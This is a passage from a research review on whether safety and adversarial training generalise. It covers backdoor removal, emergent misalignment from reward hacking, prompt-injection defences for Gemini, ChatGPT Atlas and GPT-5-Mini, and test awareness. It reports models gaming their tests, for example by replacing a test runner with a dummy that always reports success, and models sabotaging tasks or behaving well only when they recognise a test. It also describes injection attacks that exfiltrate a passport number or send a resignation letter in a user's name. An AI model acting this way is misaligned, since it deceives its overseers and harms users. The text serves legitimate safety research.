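Other methods are also meant to work without the trigger, but *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports that their results vary across models and kinds of attack. One of these methods, BEEAR, searches for perturbations that bring out the unwanted response, as latent adversarial training does.

Kim and colleagues' own method needs the trigger, but it reveals a general risk that removing a backdoor can also weaken a model's refusals. They estimated a backdoor direction by comparing activations for triggered and ordinary answers. When they edited a model's weights to remove this direction, the backdoor became weaker but the model gave more harmful answers, because the direction overlapped with directions that control refusal. Most of the overlap lay outside the main refusal direction, so they had to protect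 four directions to preserve the refusals. A developer who checks only whether the backdoor is gone could miss this damage.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a defender who knows of one backdoor can remove others by training that one away. The researchers studied six models that each had up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. Two triggers changed the language of the output, two changed its sentiment, two changed its capitalisation, and two produced fixed sentences such as "MY NAME IS BOB". For 20 steps, the researchers trained a model on ordinary text in which 1% of the samples contained one of the triggers, followed by the normal continuation. This taught the model to ignore that trigger, and the researchers then tested the other triggers.

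In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either capitalisation backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of every other kind. A control model trained on text without triggers kept all its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the suppression.

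If the models had learned a general rule to ignore strings of strange words, the fixed sentences should have disappeared too, since they had the same type of trigger. Bouger and colleagues propose that removal spreads when two backdoors require similar changes inside the network. To test this, they measured how much each removal shifted the activations of each model component. Removals that produced similar patterns of shifts tended to affect each other's backdoors. This suggests that training affected hidden behaviours because they relied on the same parts of the network, not because the models learned what their overseers objected to.

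*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect across 115 experiments. The defender trains in a new backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains it away. Adding the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training it away removed almost all the rest. When up to four backdoors had been installed together, adding the new one erased only about 36%, but removing one known backdoor from the group also removed 52 of the 60 others. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes much the same procedure.

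These removal rates are encouraging, but the eight out of 60 that survived would still matter if any led to serious harm. The known and unknown backdoors may also have been more alike than they would be in practice, since the experimenters often created both. Bouger and colleagues partly address this by using the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the language-switching backdoors during the original training. They found that removing a backdoor from one stage of training could also remove one from another stage.

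### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* by MacDiarmid and colleagues, examines misbehaviour that arose during training. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the task, for example by making the testing program report success. The researchers taught a model about some hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave on tests that had little to do with hacking, including tests of sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.

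MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests but persisted on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by taking actions. In the worst case, the rate of misbehaviour was still 70% of what it had been before safety training, so a model that had sabotaged 20% of tasks would still sabotage 14%. MacDiarmid and colleagues called the result context-dependent misalignment.

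Broader safety training worked better than safety training on chat prompts. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) lists diverse safety training among three measures that worked in Anthropic's study, and *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) also describes it as successful. This suggests that the chat prompts failed because they covered too few situations, not because safety training can't change this kind of misbehaviour.

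If the model had learned from the chats what its overseers object to, it should also have stopped sabotaging agentic tasks. Instead, it apparently learned something closer to a local rule about how to behave in a chat, as the patchwork account predicts. The result is weaker evidence for a reachable-distribution proxy, because developers could easily have included agentic tasks in the safety training. The training also didn't involve a repeated search for failures, and a red team that looked at agentic tasks would probably have found the problem quickly.

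The other two successful measures were preventing hacking and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers add a training instruction that permits the bad behaviour, such as a statement that hacking is allowed on this task. The idea is that a model that hacks with permission is less likely to start misbehaving in general. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's study. The tests behind that figure did not include the instruction.

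In their own smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction can become a trigger for misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that called for wrong answers. When they put the same instruction in front of unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on answers that included written reasoning also weakened the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. In Anthropic's training, the model wrote its own answers and reasoning, which may be part of why inoculation worked well there.

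### How much chat training leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues also recreated the chat-training result with GPT-4o. They first trained it on code with security flaws. Such training is known to make a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Then they trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful chats. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a system prompt that told it to format its answer as a Python string.

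After training on 10,000 chats, the model gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding prompt. With the prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The experiment used three training runs and 100 answers per question, so 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. Dubiński and colleagues accurately present this as a failure to eliminate the misbehaviour, though chat training came close to doing so.

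Mixing the chats with the flawed code hid much more of the misalignment than adding them afterwards. When 20% of the training data was flawed code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time without the coding prompt and 22.3% of the time with it. A developer who used only the standard questions would have found two models nearly identical, even though one was about 50 times as likely to misbehave when the prompt mentioned code.

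Far less misbehavior remained after chat training here than on Anthropic's agentic tests. This may be because a question with an instruction about Python formatting is still a chat question, so chat training could carry over to it, while sabotaging a long coding task is much less like anything in the chat data. The two studies also used different models and training methods, which may also explain part of the difference.

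### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

There is good reason to doubt that findings from backdoored models apply to misbehaviour that arises by accident. With a backdoor, someone chose the behaviour, tied it to an arbitrary string and trained the model until the string reliably triggered it. Accidental misbehaviour may depend on looser conditions and appear in more places, giving a red team more chances to find it.

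Dubiński and colleagues' experiments partly support this. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona it seemed to forbid. Such loose cues are easier to hit than a secret string but harder to list in advance. Even a tester who finds the right cue can easily miss rare failures. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 has only about a one-in-three chance of including a misaligned one.

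Planted backdoors may also be less artificial than they look, because they can reuse components the model already has. Bouger and colleagues recount earlier work on language-switching backdoors, which found that the triggers acted largely through attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the model already used to represent the output language.

Anthropic's study is a more direct reply, because the difference between chats and agentic tasks emerged without anyone choosing it as a trigger. Eshuijs and colleagues found another example of selective misbehaviour that comes from rewards. They trained 11 models with simulated users, half of whom rewarded harmful or flattering answers. Models could learn from cues in the prompt to treat these users worse than the rest. Larger models did this less in a therapy-like setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more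 in a general advice setting (+0.81). The researchers set up the rewards and cues but didn't train the models on examples of the harmful answers.

It is less clear how natural Anthropic's case is. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The models often learned to hack, but broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small Olmo model that had learned about the hacks from synthetic documents misbehaved 12.8% of the time on average across six tests, but nearly all of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate was 65%. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't seen this in their models.

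Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks that the models could cheat on, without giving them any knowledge of the hacks. Both models found ways to cheat. One replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The cheating spread to some new tasks, but scores on Anthropic's six misalignment tests stayed near zero, even when the models were told during training that hacking was evil. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that synthetic documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. They also say that their training may have been too weak to produce broader misbehaviour.

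Both reproductions tested whether reward hacking spreads into other misbehaviour, but neither tested whether chat training then hides it. The evidence for the 70% figure therefore still comes only from Anthropic's closed models, and Eshuijs and colleagues note that the study is hard to reproduce because it gives limited detail about the training.

The natural case only partly answers the objection. It shows that a model can behave well in one setting and badly in another without anyone planting the difference, although the researchers did set up some of the conditions. But developers could test the setting where the model behaved badly, and broader training helped. The planted cases show that an exception can survive when the red team doesn't have the trigger. No experiment described here found an exception that arose by accident and then survived a determined search. A model that recognises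 tests could use that recognition as the cue for such an exception. Experimenters could investigate whether this happens by training a reward-hacking model against failures in chats and most kinds of agentic task, then testing it on a kind of task that the red team never had access to.

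## Production models hardened against attackers

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models or models in which researchers had planted a fault. Companies that run AI products train much larger models on failures their own attackers find, and some have published what changed. The figures below from Google DeepMind and OpenAI are self-reported.

Much of this work concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads while working for a user. An agent that has learned only to recognize attacks would miss hidden instructions in an unfamiliar style, but one that has learned whose instructions to follow should ignore the attacker's in any style.

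### Gemini and the hidden instruction

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against these attacks. In a typical test, a user asks for a summary of the latest email, which contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email function with the right address and passport number.

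The researchers generated conversations for training that involved many tools and kinds of private information. They ran automated attacks, including TAP, and used the results to generate thousands more successful attacks. To get good answers, they added a warning after the retrieved text telling the model not to expose private information. They then trained Gemini on the answers that did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker, and also used reinforcement learning.

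This training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The researchers then optimised new attacks directly against Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor Critic produce attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds a string of random tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
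|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 | 98.6 | 0 |

Gemini had looked much more robust against stored attacks than against adaptive ones. When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools not used in training, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini's robustness without the adaptive tests.

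It is less clear whether the protection carried over to the new tool. The average success rate fell by about 47 percentage points for both tools, but on the calendar most of that drop came from Beam Search, and TAP still succeeded almost every time. A rule tied to the email tool doesn't explain these results either, since Actor Critic's success rate fell by 38% of its starting value on both tools. Beam Search's success rate of zero also may not mean the model is robust. In tests of other defences, the researchers found that attacks optimised against a defended model sometimes did worse than attacks carried over from an undefended one. They suspect that a defence can mislead the search without making the model robust.

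All three attack methods also supplied training data, so these results don't test a held-out method. Shi and colleagues call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable". The comparison also lacks a Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, and the two models differ in much more than that training. The researchers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater capability made it easier to attack in ordinary language. If so, the training helped more against TAP and Actor Critic than the table shows.

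On the hardest case, the warning alone worked far better than the training. It cut TAP's success rate on the calendar task to 10.8% for Gemini 2.0, and to 6.2% for the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. Gemini 2.0 could therefore already withhold the passport number when told to, so a lack of ability doesn't explain its failure without the warning. But the warning forbids revealing any private information, which is a cruder rule than "ignore the attacker" and would also block a user who wants to send a passport number to a travel agent.

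### A browser agent without published success rates

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for an agent that clicks and types in a user's browser. The attacker, a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, proposes a hidden instruction. A simulator runs the browser agent on it, and the attacker revises the instruction after seeing the agent's reasoning and actions.

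One attack hid instructions in an email. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name. Other attacks steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human red team hadn't found. OpenAI trained the agent against its attacker, focusing on attacks that still worked, and released the new model to all Atlas users.

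OpenAI's account shows that a strong automated attacker could still find serious failures, but it doesn't show what the agent learned from training on them. OpenAI gives no success rates for trained, held-out or adaptive attacks, before or after the update.

OpenAI also strengthened safeguards around the model in the same update, so even an overall success rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model follows 40% of hidden instructions and a separate filter stops three quarters of the resulting actions, so 10% of attacks succeed. After an update, 5% succeed. The model may now follow 20% of the instructions, or it may be unchanged and the filter may now stop 87.5% of the actions. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Gemini without its outer safeguards, but people who attack a finished product usually see only the combined result.

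Outsiders also can't tell whether an attack was held out of training, because developers don't publish all their training data. A new attack may fail because the developer trained the model on something very similar. A successful attack is more informative because it shows that a weakness remains, but the training may have failed to transfer, or the model may have learned poorly from attacks it had already seen.

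### Ranking instructions by source

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's attempt to teach a more general rule. Instructions from the system rank above those from the application's developer, then come the user's, and last any text that a tool returns. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of answers still allowed after the higher-ranked instructions, and $C_i$ the set that the next instruction allows. Then

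$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some answer satisfies both},\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the system requires a particular data format and the user asks for French, the model should give French text in that format. If the user asks the model to abandon the format, it should ignore the request.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks, such as never revealing a certain PIN. An attacker model searched for messages that made the current version break the rule, and a short program checked each answer. To discourage needless refusals, they added tasks that only looked forbidden. In one, the system message included a password and a note that it wasn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counted as a failure.

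OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) compares GPT-5-Mini before and after the training, a comparison the Gemini report lacks. However, the paper describes the trained version as an internal model, so the results don't come from a deployed product.

The model became more robust to several held-out attacks, including fake system messages and prompts people had written in an earlier red-teaming campaign. The next table gives the percentage of cases the model handled correctly on tasks from outside the training collection.

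| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between system and user | 84 | 95 |
| Conflicts between developer and user | 83 | 95 |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86 | 86 |
| OpenAI's stored prompt injections | 44 | 100 |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes prompt injection | 88 | 91 |

The training tasks were simple enough for a program to grade, but the model also improved in conversations that need a judge. When the system message contained a safety policy, unsafe answers fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model stayed helpful. This is the best evidence from a developer that training against attacks can teach a model more than how to resist those particular attacks. By contrast, the effects of Anthropic's chat-like safety training did not extend to some agentic tasks.

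However, a general rule about rank should also have helped with conflicts between system and developer, where the score didn't change. The remaining failures there may have had another cause, such as instructions that were hard to interpret. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), an outside study, gives another reason for caution about how far such rules extend. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4% on its tests with many ranks of instruction, where at least about 80% should have been attainable. The paper contrasts this with GPT-5's reported accuracy above 99% on tests with two ranks. The models differ, and handling many ranks may require a separate skill, so this isn't a direct test of OpenAI's training method.

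Without the tasks that only looked forbidden, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the score on harmless controls fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and helpfulness fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. With them, the model did about as well as before on harmless tasks from the outside collection TensorTrust (90%, compared with 91%), but it lost some general quality. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chats fell from 71% to 66%.

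Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts, with a shared bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made about 60% more attempts per task against the trained model. The rate fell to 7.1% when a second copy of the model checked each answer. The tasks came from the training collection, so the experiment tested new attacks in familiar situations.

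When an automated attacker trained against the finished model, its success rate started low and climbed steadily. The model had therefore become harder to attack, but an attacker that kept learning could still find weaknesses.

### Fixes chosen by an automated researcher

Developers can also overfit to a test without training on it, by trying many training methods and keeping whichever scores best. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents run this kind of search. The agents looked for ways to correct ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and prompt injection, mostly in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents didn't have to use adversarial training, but the study bears on the same problem of whether a fix for measured failures also works on unmeasured ones.

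For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. If $b$ is the original score and $s$ the score after training, the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves is

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap.

The fixes mostly worked on other tests too. For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen methods separately with Petri, in which one language model invents scenarios and tries to draw bad behaviour from another. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

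The hidden benchmarks weren't very different from the visible ones, because the researchers had chosen benchmarks that measured the same mechanism. For power seeking, the hidden benchmark used different games from the same collection.

The range of visible benchmarks mattered. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2.0% on a second and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. In a similar experiment with jailbreaks, three teams each optimised one benchmark, and the average change on the others was close to zero. The patchwork account predicts this weak transfer, which makes success on one benchmark poor evidence of a general fix.

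In the winning method for deception, for example, an agent tried to avoid such shortcuts by training the model on pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting any added text. The agent gave this rationale before training, so it doesn't establish what the model learned.

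Anthropic's announcement claims that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the paper is more cautious. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the reported methods as preserving general capability, and the revised version adds "largely". Scores for following precise instructions fell for all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but the check could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten scores would fall about once in a thousand times. Some fixes share a starting model, so the tests aren't fully independent, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

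Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and about 2,400 training examples, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. Here, though, the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so this result is weak evidence about behaviour on other tests.

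### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

A test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test, even if nobody used it for training or selection. Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI models to reason from written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a task. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

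The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. They concluded that test awareness may explain part of the fall in covert actions, though how much is unclear. Like anti-scheming training, a separate training run focused on capabilities also increased test awareness, from about 2% to 20.6%.

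*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a related result from Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models almost never misbehaved in tests but often identified them as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, misbehaviour increased. The paper says this suggests that awareness, not genuine alignment, drove the observed improvement. The result as described shows only that awareness contributed. Showing that awareness explained the whole improvement would require evidence that suppressing it returns misbehaviour to its earlier level, and that suppressing unrelated activity does not.

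Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also badly underestimate its awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates unprompted awareness, which the model mentions by itself, from prompted awareness, its ability to tell tests from real use when asked. The two can move in opposite directions. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

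A test can still be valid when the model suspects it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that if test tasks match those in real use, a task that makes the model suspicious in a test should also do so in real use, so the result would still be representative. Cues that appear only in tests are more dangerous, because a model that behaves well only when it notices such a cue would pass every test that contains one. Developers can remove some of these cues by building tests from real user tasks, but they can't do this for a serious opportunity for sabotage that has never come up in real use.
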